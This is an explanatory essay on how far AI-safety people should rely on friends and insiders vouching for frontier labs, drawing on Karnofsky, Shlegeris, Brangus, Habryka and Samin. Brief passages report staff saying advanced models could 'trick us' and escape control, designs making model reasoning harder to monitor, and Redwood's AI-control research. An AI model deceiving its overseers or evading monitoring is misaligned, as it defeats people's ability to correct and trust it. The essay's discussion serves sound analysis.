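# Personal trust networks and insider vouching as evidence about AI labs

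## Who the insiders are and what they can tell outsiders

A few companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most here. People call these companies labs because several began as research groups, though they are now large businesses that sell products. The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, writers and advocates, some of them inside the labs, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and who work to make that less likely.

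Its members often have to decide how far to trust a lab. They can learn only some of what they need from published documents, so many of them ask someone they know, such as an old housemate on the safety team or a colleague who took a job there two years ago. Insiders are current or former employees, board members or close advisers of a lab. An insider vouches for a lab or its leaders by assuring others, from personal knowledge, that they can be trusted. People who share most of the same fears about AI disagree sharply about how much that assurance is worth. They argue most about Anthropic, because its founders set it up as the company that would put safety first.

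### How the labs and the safety community are linked

Anthropic came out of a personal network. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with a group of colleagues in late 2020, partly because they thought it was favouring commercial products over safety research, as Mathews and Goldman report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (2025). Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was once Dario's roommate. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published policy matching safeguards to levels of AI capability.

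Others have made the same move from funder to lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy before he left to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Staff also move between labs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, now works at Anthropic under Jan Leike. Leike ran safety research at OpenAI until May 2024, when he left and publicly criticised the company.

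The organisations that check the labs draw on the same people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from frontier labs, and it has hired from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded. He later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These details come from Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

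Transformer reports that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or in a frontier lab. Many of these researchers discuss their work on a web forum, LessWrong, and on a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members are expected to earn "significant trust" from existing ones. The Alignment Forum's moderators do not consider a job in alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) sufficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that vetting was "just so much easier" with people he already knew.

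The field was tiny for a decade, so the people in it naturally know one another, and there is nothing sinister in that. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled the resulting tensions in good faith. Because of these ties, a member of the community who wants to know what a lab is like can usually get an answer within a day, rarely from a stranger.

### What outsiders cannot see

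People ask because so much goes on out of view. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed designs for models that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps, which would make it harder for people to monitor them. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to a proposal against such designs in an internal channel that included the company's chief scientist. He later discussed a similar proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Outsiders could read about this in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but only after OpenAI had fired him and two colleagues. (The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and they dispute that.)

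Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models. At least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced ones, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning, outside researchers who write papers with senior staff at both companies, say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Formal access gives outsiders only some of the missing information. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but told employees to withhold some categories of information, including model architectures, according to Hindustan Times.

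What leaders think is even harder to observe. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. If he is right, public statements understate how worried these people are, but outsiders have to take his word for it.

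The problem also affects published research. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

Insiders can't necessarily see all this. Access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. A friend on one team may know that team's mood very well but have no idea what the chief executive would do if a competitor were about to pull ahead. Perhaps nobody knows, including the chief executive. Outsiders often want insiders to predict how a company will act under pressure it has not yet faced, and working at the company is of limited help in predicting that.

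### Five kinds of informal evidence

"My friend at the lab says it's fine" can cover several quite different things, and they deserve different amounts of weight.

**A report of a specific fact** is the easiest to use, because somebody else can check it. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many company projects, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. An auditor could quickly check this. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security, which could be true whether or not the five people are right.

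**A judgement of character** is a claim about what people are like, such as that the leaders are honest or the culture is serious. It draws on knowledge that outsiders lack, and they have almost no way to check it. Carlsmith had heard complaints that Anthropic's staff were prone to groupthink and overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of commercial incentives. He found this hard to assess from the outside and planned to see what he thought once he was there. Brangus, a blogger on AI risk, makes a more basic objection in *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, which is that a verdict on the people one knows doesn't transfer to the whole company, because a company that size has many layers and competing incentives, and its leaders disagree with one another.

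**The choice to join or stay** looks like stronger evidence than talk because the person gives something up, but what it implies is less obvious. Carlsmith wrote that there was "some signal" in his move, since he felt more comfortable going to Anthropic than to some of its competitors. He also wrote that the technology had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thought, without great confidence, that the company did more good than harm overall, but wrote that he could have justified working there even if it didn't. Someone who took his job as an endorsement would have missed most of these views.

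Coxon's case shows another problem. He had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of its reputation for prioritising safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. To the extent that the reputation drew him in, an outsider who already knew of it would be double-counting if they also treated his decision to join as evidence that the reputation was deserved.

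**A resignation** is the reverse choice, and how much it tells outsiders depends a good deal on what the person says when leaving. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in early 2026 with a post about how hard it is to let values govern actions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes him as having seen this in himself, in the organisation and in society at large. A reader can't tell from that which decision, if any, he objected to. Coxon was more definite. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though not fake, as Stanciuc points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He also said that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

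Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, but they seem to agree on the size of the risk. They differ over what a person who believes this ought to do, so an outsider who infers from their choices that they disagree about the risk will misread both.

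**Silence** is the kind of evidence people most often read too much into. Brangus reports that readers mistake a lack of public criticism for approval, even though nobody publishes a list of everyone they object to and many safety researchers withhold criticism to stay on good terms with the labs whose models they need.

### Decisions that lean on this evidence

The most personal decision is where to work, but it also affects other people. Top researchers are scarce enough to have leverage over their employers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep them. If safety-minded researchers choose a lab on a friend's word and the friend is wrong, they take that leverage to the wrong company.

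Funders also have to judge whether the labs will behave well. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. A funder who expects the labs to behave well has reason to pay for technical research that the labs can use, while one who doesn't will want more of the money to go to investigators and independent auditors.

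Outsiders can check what a policy proposal says without relying on an insider's word, but their trust in a lab can affect how much the terms worry them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, went through a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. A stop order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Such weak powers should worry readers a lot unless they are confident that Anthropic would stop on its own, in which case they might not mind, at least as far as Anthropic is concerned.

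### How far one friend's word should move a belief

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab will keep a costly safety promise. A friend who works there would vouch for the lab with probability 0.9 if it will keep the promise and 0.6 if it won't. (These numbers are invented.) If the friend vouches, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

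The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio. A belief of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60% (1.5 out of 2.5). Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such labs, 50 keep the promise, and 45 of those get a friend's assurance. The other 50 break it, and 30 of those also get one. So 45 of the 75 assurances, or 60%, are correct.

In this example, the trusted friend's word raises the outsider's belief by only ten points, even though the friend may be honest. The 0.6 chance of vouching for a bad lab could describe a friend who sincerely likes the leadership and has never seen it choose between safety and a great deal of money. Lowering that chance can raise the belief much more than making the friend likelier to vouch for a good lab. If the friend were certain to vouch for a good lab, raising 0.9 to 1, the belief would reach only 62.5%. If the chance of vouching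 for a bad lab fell from 0.6 to 0.1 instead, the ratio would become 9 and the belief would reach 90%. The outsider therefore learns more by asking a friend who would refuse to vouch for a bad lab.

The result also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. An outsider who began at 20% would only get to about 27% on the original numbers. Someone who starts at 50% and would take a job at the lab only at 75% or more needs a friend who is at least three times as likely to vouch for a good lab as for a bad one. A friend who vouches for good labs nine times in ten would have to vouch for bad ones no more than three times in ten. A second friend repeating the same executive's assurance would add less than the first did. Silence from a friend who usually vouches would count against the lab.

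The same test works roughly on real statements. Someone who has just resigned over safety will very probably call the company irresponsible, whether or not a neutral observer would, so Coxon's general verdict adds little to the fact that he left. His specific claims about what colleagues believe add more. In Hubinger's post, the remark that Anthropic is trying its best has a ratio close to 1, because a manager there would be likely to write it whether or not it was true. His statement that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence deserves far more weight, because he would be much less likely to write that if it had one, unless he is unusually gloomy about his field.

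## The case for relying on people one knows inside a lab

Holden Karnofsky knows Anthropic's leaders very well. He is married to its president, works there and once lived with its chief executive. In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he explained how he thinks other people should decide whether to trust an AI company. His advice gives some weight to knowing people at the company, but less than one might expect.

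### Judging a company by its whole record

Wiblin, the host, said many people felt burned by OpenAI and asked how much they should worry that Anthropic would go the same way. Karnofsky wouldn't discuss OpenAI, but he expected Anthropic to balance winning against behaving well, and to do it better than its competitors. He said no single pledge gave him that confidence.

He thinks people set themselves up for disappointment if they trust a company because of one governance mechanism, or because they read its safety policy as ironclad. AI changes quickly, so a promise that seemed wise at the time may later look like a mistake to the people who have to carry it out, and others will disagree with them. He would rather companies didn't make such promises. He used to be keener on unusual corporate structures, which he hoped would be hard to undo. He now describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,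 which has a growing say over who sits on the company's board, as an ongoing experiment that guarantees nothing.

Karnofsky sees two better options. An outsider can look at everything the company has done, compare it with other companies that are trying to succeed rather than with a non-profit, look at the people in charge, and then make a bet on whether to trust the company. How those people have made decisions probably matters more than how they talk. Karnofsky is comfortable making this bet, but admits he has an advantage because he knows the founders "extremely well". He thinks anyone who isn't in a position to make such a judgement should trust no AI company, and that they would lose little by this because people can do a great deal for AI safety without trusting one.

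Another part of the 80,000 Hours interview helps to explain why Karnofsky cares so much about the people. Wiblin's followers most wanted to know which capabilities would make Anthropic halt development. Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, said that he wouldn't decide by capabilities. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether a model was dangerous, he would ask his policy team and people with contacts at other companies whether a pause might push governments and other companies to act, or whether they might laugh and carry on.

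If he is right, the decision outsiders care about most could depend on how a few people read the politics at the time, which nobody can look up in a policy document. Someone who has watched those people make hard decisions for years knows something relevant, and I think this is the main reason to value personal knowledge of a lab's leaders.

### What a friend adds to the news

Karnofsky's later remarks seem to weaken the case for relying on insiders. Wiblin suggested that people joining Anthropic could judge it better because they could see how it made decisions. Karnofsky replied that nobody needs to be inside, and that "you can just read the news". With a recruit, he would go through a list of 20 things that Anthropic had done more responsibly than its competitors.

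These remarks are consistent if the public record is the main evidence and acquaintance supplements it. Knowing the founders might help someone tell whether a company delayed a launch out of caution or for lack of chips, but a person who doesn't know them can still study the record and reach a view. Someone who can't or won't study it has the option of trusting nobody.

On this account, if a friend at Anthropic calls the company responsible and, when pressed, lists six published decisions, she has added very little for an outsider who already knew about them. It would be more useful to ask what she has seen that the public hasn't, and whether any of it surprised her.

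Karnofsky's advantage is also hard to borrow, because he knows the founders and his listeners have only his word. His wife's stake in Anthropic gives them an obvious reason for caution, and he told 80,000 Hours that people shouldn't trust him in general. He wants them to consider whether what he says makes sense. When he listens to others, he asks what they know about the topic, how their view might be distorted, and how they have done in areas he understands well enough to judge.

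A friend's judgement is easier to assess than a stranger's. Over ten years, one may have heard her predict which projects would fail, whether a new manager would work out and how long her own work would take. If she was usually right, and said so when she wasn't sure, that is evidence about her judgement. Being fond of her is not evidence, although it is easily mistaken for it.

Karnofsky is wary of private confessions, too. Many people suspect that AI leaders are more frightened than they admit, and Jacob Coxon claimed this when he left Anthropic in 2026. Karnofsky had said in 2025 that this wasn't his understanding, and that he was reasonably well placed to know what the big players said in different settings. He allowed that some of them might privately tell a worried person that they also wished they could slow down, but he said they might not mean it and "you may be the one who's getting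 a misleading story". A speaker can tailor a private remark to the listener more easily than a public one, because nobody else is there to object.

His method also depends on comparison, which is hard for someone whose friends all work in one place. Karnofsky suggests that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, and that the rest should go somewhere worse. To follow this advice, a person only needs to rank the labs, not decide whether any of them deserves trust. But a friend at Anthropic who has never worked elsewhere can't say much about how Google DeepMind handles the same problem, so two friends at different labs may be more useful than five at one.

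### What Shlegeris learns from arguing with lab staff

*An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, by Buck Shlegeris, makes a different case for contact with insiders. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how companies could use AI models safely even if the models were trying to cause harm. He uses "moderates" for people like himself, who try to persuade AI companies to take fairly undemanding steps that reduce risk, and "radicals" for people who campaign for burdensome restrictions on AI development. He accepts the common complaint that moderates become too friendly to the companies, but thinks that their work also greatly improves their thinking.

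The benefit comes from the audience, since company staff know a lot about AI and about what goes on where they work. They notice if Shlegeris bluffs, and think less of him. When they find a weak step in an argument, he has to repair the argument or drop it. He expects these conversations to change his mind, and he can add caveats without losing his audience. Someone trying to win over the public or busy politicians gets much less of this correction and has to spend more effort on getting attention. Shlegeris thinks the effect is pretty big, and that many radicals he has met have become sloppy and cut off from reality.

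This argument is about how contact affects the outsider's own thinking, so it doesn't require anyone to believe an employee who vouches for the company. Shlegeris doesn't vouch for AI companies. He describes them as "complicated machines full of intelligent people", many of them well-meaning, and says the companies are heading thoughtlessly towards the destruction of the world because of ignorance, greed and personal ambition.

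Shlegeris argues that moderates make specific requests, so they can see whether anyone acts on them. He thinks radicals are more likely to be fooled by people who only claim to be on their side, though he adds that moderates have had substantial trouble with this too. Asking an insider to do something is often a better test of her assurances than asking how she feels about safety, because an insincere ally will find it easier to agree than to act.

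However, the size of the request matters. A company that took safety seriously would probably adopt a monitoring tool that required little money or effort, but so might one that planned to race ahead regardless, since the tool would make it look good. Both kinds of company are likely to say yes, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. Moderates mostly make small requests, so the responses they get are weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice.

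When readers asked whether the approach had worked, Shlegeris pointed to companies that were researching AI control, the kind of safeguard Redwood studies, and planning to some extent to adopt it. He gave Google DeepMind's safety plan as an example. One commenter thought the idea was obvious and the companies would probably have done the same anyway. Another replied that companies cut so many corners that even obvious measures may need a push from outside. Shlegeris believes his group's work made a big difference to the companies' plans, which seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion could show what would have happened without it.

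He qualified the argument himself. He called his categories probably misleading and said the advantages he listed were not strong reasons to think moderates have the right strategy. He works outside the companies and believes that working inside one carries "substantial risks" for a person's thinking. An employee who quotes him to defend her own judgement is therefore applying his argument to someone it was not about.

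### The reply that friendliness hides wrongdoing

The most direct objection came from a commenter under the post, who argued that knowing people better and spending more time with them increases the mental discomfort one must overcome to see them as doing bad things, and that it is harder still to see them as bad people, in the sense that their work does net harm. The commenter thought this was the most basic force behind regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee, and guessed that it would affect agreeable people more.

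This would make friends worse witnesses, because they might still report facts accurately but fail to draw the unpleasant conclusion from them. In the earlier invented example, a friend vouched for a bad lab with probability 0.6, and warmth towards colleagues could raise that number.

Another commenter thought the downside was smaller here, because moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't doing anything bad. There might be a weaker indirect effect if those researchers had grown used to helping with the rest of the company's work and passed on their attitudes. The first commenter agreed that this was a fair point.

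I agree that it reduces the bias, since the moderate can't be corrupted by people they never meet, but it also reduces what the moderate can learn. If nearly all of their contacts are on the safety team, they have little first-hand knowledge of the executives who decide whether to train the next model.

A separate comment questioned the quality of the correction that Shlegeris values. Company staff test an outsider's ideas against reality as people at AI companies interpret it. They leave some assumptions unchallenged because they share them, and they treat some constraints as fixed. Over time, the outsider may pick up their blind spots along with their knowledge. For example, staff may quickly spot a mistake about how a monitoring system works but never ask whether the company should be building the model.

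The disagreement is also about which questions matter. A commenter with experience at OpenAI said that politics between factions usually holds up big changes within companies much more than a lack of technical knowledge does. Another, who admitted to never having really worked at a big company, bet that this was only because people there usually know the technical details, and that not knowing them would hold things up more. Someone replied that people can argue in detail about which training run to do, but decisions such as replacing the chief executive or changing the mission statement rest mostly on alliances and broad intuitions. Shlegeris has a good case on questions like which training run to do, but whether a company would stop if it had to looks much more like a question about replacing the chief executive.

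Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected more fundamentally. He argued that moderates select for opinions that sound reasonable in their social circle. His examples, from the circle around Open Philanthropy and the AI companies, were a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI around 2050 and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. Other commenters said he had misdescribed Carlsmith's report, and he accepted the correction. They also said that finding some moderates who were wrong doesn't answer an argument about the advantages of working as a moderate, and at least one of them still thought the 2050 forecast looked reasonable.

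Two disputed forecasts can't show that friendship caused an error, but they are a reason to check whether a group's members reached their view separately. Ten friends who all find a lab reassuring are less persuasive if they go to the same parties and would feel awkward disagreeing.

### Why knowledge often rests on character

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) and *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that much of our best knowledge depends on relying on other people's word. Modern research needs teams, because gathering and analysing the data takes too long or costs too much for one person, or because the work calls for several specialties. Rolin, in *Trust in Science*, cites Hardwig on this point.

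A member of such a team often can't check a colleague's part of the work because she lacks the training or the time. Hardwig saw two ways to describe her position. Either only the team as a whole knows the result, since only the team has all the evidence, or each member knows it at second hand, without having all the evidence. Both conflict with the traditional view that a person knows something because she has the evidence for it herself.

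If she does know the result at second hand, her belief is only as reliable as her colleague, so Hardwig concluded that it depends on his character. The colleague must be truthful, competent and conscientious in the work, and must have a fair idea of the limits of his own competence.

*Epistemic Trust*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes indirect ways in which scientists assess whether a colleague is trustworthy, and divides the question into whether he is knowledgeable and whether he is truthful. Philosophers distinguish this kind of trust from "non-evidential trust", which Wallbank and Reisner discuss in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief*. It is a disposition to believe someone out of optimism about their good nature, whatever the evidence. An outsider is likely to have both kinds of trust in a friend at a lab, but only trust based on evidence gives much reason to change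 a belief about the company.

Some philosophers of science reject Hardwig's conclusion, arguing that researchers can use one another's results without trusting one another. Still, his argument works against the crude objection that outsiders shouldn't believe insiders' claims they can't verify, since the same rule would prevent physicists from believing most of physics.

### From a witness to a company

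Hardwig's scientist vouches for a result she obtained herself, whereas a friend at a lab who says "they'll do the right thing" is vouching for other people's future conduct. The friend may be truthful, competent and careful in her own work and still have no good grounds for that prediction. Her character gives outsiders good reason to think she believes what she says, but it supports the prediction itself only if she has evidence to pass on.

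Hardwig's requirement that a witness know the limits of her knowledge is especially useful here. A friend who says "I know my team would object, but I've no idea whether anyone would listen" is a better witness than one who is sure how the whole company would act.

Even a senior insider depends on colleagues for much of what he thinks about his company. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Anthropic argued loudly enough for strong regulation, Karnofsky mostly abstained. He said he wasn't on the policy team and was happy to leave those judgements to people with more experience of Washington. He thought Anthropic had been right not to publicly support a licensing regime for AI some years earlier, but he hadn't been there and didn't know whether it had secretly supported one. Deferring like this is sensible in a large organisation, and Hardwig would expect it. But an outsider who relied on Karnofsky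 about Anthropic's policy work would be relying on the policy team, whom they may never have met.

*Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) tries to show how believing on trust can amount to knowledge, and allows that one might trust an institution or a tradition as well as a person. This could work for a laboratory with a long history of sound measurements, where bad results get caught no matter who is on shift. For an AI company, the nearest equivalents would be its safety policy and its governance structure, and Karnofsky warns against relying on either. If he is right, outsiders have to rely on the people inside the company instead.

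*An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) concludes that Hardwig's account of trust among scientists translates less well into democratic life than many have assumed. It contrasts that trust with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposed knowledge from above. The contrast matters for AI labs because members of a research team can question one another, and a colleague who misleads them may face consequences. An outsider can question a friend at a lab, but usually not the friend's chief executive.

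Trust in a lab's leaders carries over only partly to the lab itself, as a small calculation shows (the numbers are again invented). Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab's leaders sincerely put safety first. Because investors, competitors and governments also affect what the lab does, he thinks it would keep a costly promise 60% of the time under sincere leaders and 20% of the time under others. He therefore puts the overall chance that it will keep the promise at 40%.

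An outsider might think there is a 50% chance that a lab's leaders are sincere about a promise, a 60% chance that the company will keep it if they are, and a 20% chance if they aren't. He then believes the promise will be kept with 40% probability. If a friend who knows the leaders well persuades him that they are 90% likely to be sincere, that rises to 0.9 × 60% plus 0.1 × 20%, which is 56%. His estimate of the leaders' sincerity has risen 40 points, but his estimate of whether the company will keep the promise has risen only 16. If he had put the chances of the promise being kept at 90% with sincere leaders and 10% with others, the friend's assurance would have raised his estimate from 50% to 82%.

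Two outsiders can agree that a friend at a lab is honest and perceptive but disagree about how much her word should count, because they disagree about how much freedom the lab's leaders have. Karnofsky's answer about pausing gives each some support. He thinks the hard cases call for judgement, which makes the leaders matter. He also thinks the judgement should depend on how governments and other companies would react, which an outsider can't learn by knowing Anthropic's founders.

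The case for relying on personal knowledge is therefore strongest for someone who knows the decision-makers, has seen them give up something valuable, and believes they will still be in charge when the important decisions are made. Karnofsky may be in that position with Anthropic. Most people with a friend at a lab know someone several levels below the decision-makers. That friend is also guessing about the leaders, though probably with better information.

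## The case for discounting insiders or trusting no company

Brangus, who blogs about AI risk, wrote his post about Anthropic for people like his 2015 self, who already feared what AI could do but knew little about the people working on it. He expects such people looking at the labs today to think better of Anthropic than they should. He blames this partly on what well-informed people say and don't say, and partly on the habit of treating a company like a person.

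### Why sympathetic outsiders may think too well of Anthropic

People tend to compare Anthropic with the other labs, and Brangus agrees that it comes out ahead. He considers OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, more irresponsible and less principled, and he isn't sure about Google DeepMind. But he doubts that the average lab is a sensible standard, since the labs' own chief executives admit that their work could end in disaster. He imagines a handful of companies building portals to bring superior beings into our world. A company that occasionally lobbied for portal regulation would look better than the others, but a sane onlooker would still ask how any of this was legal.

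Holden Karnofsky recommends comparing labs with one another, which Brangus warns against. That comparison suits someone choosing where to work, but someone deciding whether to worry less about a lab needs to know how dangerous it is, and they can learn little about that from its rank.

Outsiders who take a researcher's silence for approval also read too much into praise. When a researcher commends Anthropic for one good decision, readers assume she admires the whole company, and Anthropic's employees sometimes cite such remarks as evidence that the company is great. Brangus occasionally praises Anthropic, partly so that its staff will think he is reasonable.

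Brangus writes that the employees earn millions of dollars, hold stock worth millions and have made close friends at work. He has the impression that colleagues frown on anyone who is openly very critical of the company. He thinks some employees are brilliant and highly principled, but that people in their position would find it very hard to conclude that they and their friends were making the world worse, even if it were true. He would therefore treat their opinion of how well alignment is going with a lot of caution.

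Brangus doesn't measure this pressure, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how much it could matter. Suppose an employee with no stake in the answer would have a 90% chance of vouching for a good lab and a 10% chance of vouching for a bad one. The ratio is 9, as in the earlier example, so her assurance raises an outsider's belief that the lab is good from 50% to 90%. Now suppose that half of all employees would vouch for the lab whatever it did, and that the outsider can't tell which half a friend belongs to. Then 95% of employees would vouch for a good lab (all of the loyal half and 90% of the rest), and 55% would vouch for a bad one. The ratio falls to about 1.7, and the outsider's belief rises only to about 63%.

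Criticism is still strong evidence in this example. Only the independent half ever refuse to vouch, and they refuse nine times as often at a bad lab, so one refusal still lowers the belief from 50% to 10%. Outsiders should give more weight to an insider's criticism of her employer than to her praise, provided that few critics would have complained whatever the lab was like. They should discount criticism from someone who left after a personal quarrel, just as they discount praise from insiders who would vouch for any lab.

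### Habryka's comparison with FTX

Oliver Habryka had far better contacts than the reader Brangus has in mind. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. In 2021 Lightcone opened an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes, and between 500 and 600 people used it. In January 2023, shortly after the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Habryka sent the office's members messages explaining why Lightcone was closing it. These were later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

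Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to being the good guys who do a lot of capabilities research, gain influence and then behave more carefully than everyone else. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he could barely tell their moral character from that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he wrote, Anthropic was just another competitor in an arms race.

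Habryka was describing what he could detect, and Anthropic's leaders may still be admirable people. If he would have formed much the same impression of FTX's leaders, his impression has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change an outsider's estimate. This is a problem for anyone who relies on well-connected friends, because Habryka had spent almost a decade building this community's institutions and thought of himself as generally in the loop. In the discussion that followed, someone else from Lightcone guessed that they would have invited FTX's founder to work in the office if it had existed five years earlier and he had asked.

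The rest of what Habryka wrote weakens the remark somewhat. He said he wasn't confident about the details. In an older note posted alongside it, he suspected that some of his gloom came from feeling alienated as his social circle became more professional. He was also writing before Anthropic had published its RSP, when outsiders had much less of a record to judge it by. One commenter thought Lightcone's staff were too quick to infer a bad system from several bad events. The commenter still found the FTX comparison fair, and wanted a clear account of who holds power at the labs and what those people believe about the risk.

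### Whether anyone can trust a company

Brangus would rather people stopped asking whether to trust Anthropic. He thinks many outsiders have no definite beliefs about the company and just count its staff among "our guys". He considers that a mistake with any organisation of that size. He doesn't recommend suspicion either. He expects some parts of Anthropic to make real sacrifices on principle and others to break promises and mislead people, because different parts face different incentives.

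He still advises people to watch the leaders' integrity over time, because they have an outsized effect on what the company does. This is in slight tension with his claim that no individual can steer it very much.

A commenter made a similar argument under a post in which Mikhail Samin, a writer on AI risk, called Anthropic untrustworthy unless its governance changes. The commenter wrote that it was "sort of a type error" to speak of trusting Anthropic or not. In programming, a type error is applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. The commenter appears to be Buck Shlegeris, because he mentions having agreed at 23 to work on a non-public project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety non-profit, which fits Shlegeris's career.

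He reasons that executives, employees, directors, contractors and investors each influence different things Anthropic does. He thinks people mostly use the word "trust" when deciding whether to make the company more powerful, for instance by working on its models' capabilities.

The commenter still thinks that most of Anthropic's staff trust it too much. One way to be trustworthy is to say things that let others guess what you'll do in many different situations, and he definitely doesn't think Anthropic does this. It's hard to take any company literally, and he considers Anthropic's leaders less devoted to truthfulness than the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. He believes many employees understand AI risk less well because they take the leaders at their word so readily.

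If he's right, a friend who repeats what the leaders told a staff meeting is no check on the leaders.

The commenter wasn't sure this does much harm, since second-guessing the leaders usefully takes a lot of knowledge and most safety-minded employees spend their time on their own jobs. He also thought the leaders had sometimes been right to do things those employees would have disliked. Asked for an example, he said it was probably good that Anthropic had advanced the frontier, though he thought its leaders had been either dishonest about this or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour.

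He has a separate worry about what the leaders believe. They're much less afraid than he is that AI models will turn out to be badly misaligned, so he expects them to keep building more powerful models when the evidence of danger is ambiguous. He says this has nothing to do with honesty. An outsider who was certain that Anthropic's leaders are sincere would still need to know whether they would recognise the danger, and a character reference doesn't help much with that.

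Another commenter agreed that anyone who treats a company or a country as one coherent person will predict it badly, because it contains factions. But the commenter argued that a company still makes decisions, and people can trust or distrust it to do what it says. Similarly, a democracy may be unreliable in keeping its promises even if many of the individuals in it are reliable.

This commenter added that trust in individuals doesn't always carry over to the decisions they make together. Suppose a lab with three honest directors has promised to pause if a model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Ana believes both and votes to pause. Raj thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are good enough, so he votes to continue. Chloe thinks the safeguards are inadequate but the model is harmless, so she also votes to continue. The lab carries on even though most of the board believes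 the model is dangerous, most of it believes the safeguards are inadequate, and a friend could truthfully have vouched for all three directors.

The first commenter seems to have replied that he didn't really disagree, except with how Samin had interpreted some of his evidence. Arguing over the word is less useful than asking how well Anthropic's past statements predicted what it did. People can look up much of that without asking a friend.

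### Samin's attempt at a public record

In a November 2025 LessWrong post, Samin compared Anthropic's promises, policies and lobbying positions with what the company later did. His examples include private assurances about the frontier, as well as severance terms that stopped people from criticising the company.

Readers can check some of this themselves by comparing versions of Anthropic's RSP. The October 2023 version committed the company to manage its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. According to Samin, later versions dropped this commitment and Anthropic never announced the change.

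Samin also cites Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, who warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI, posed a risk to smaller companies. The bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for a final training run. Samin says Anthropic also requested nine changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. By his count, the company got five in full and three in part, but still didn't formally support the bill.

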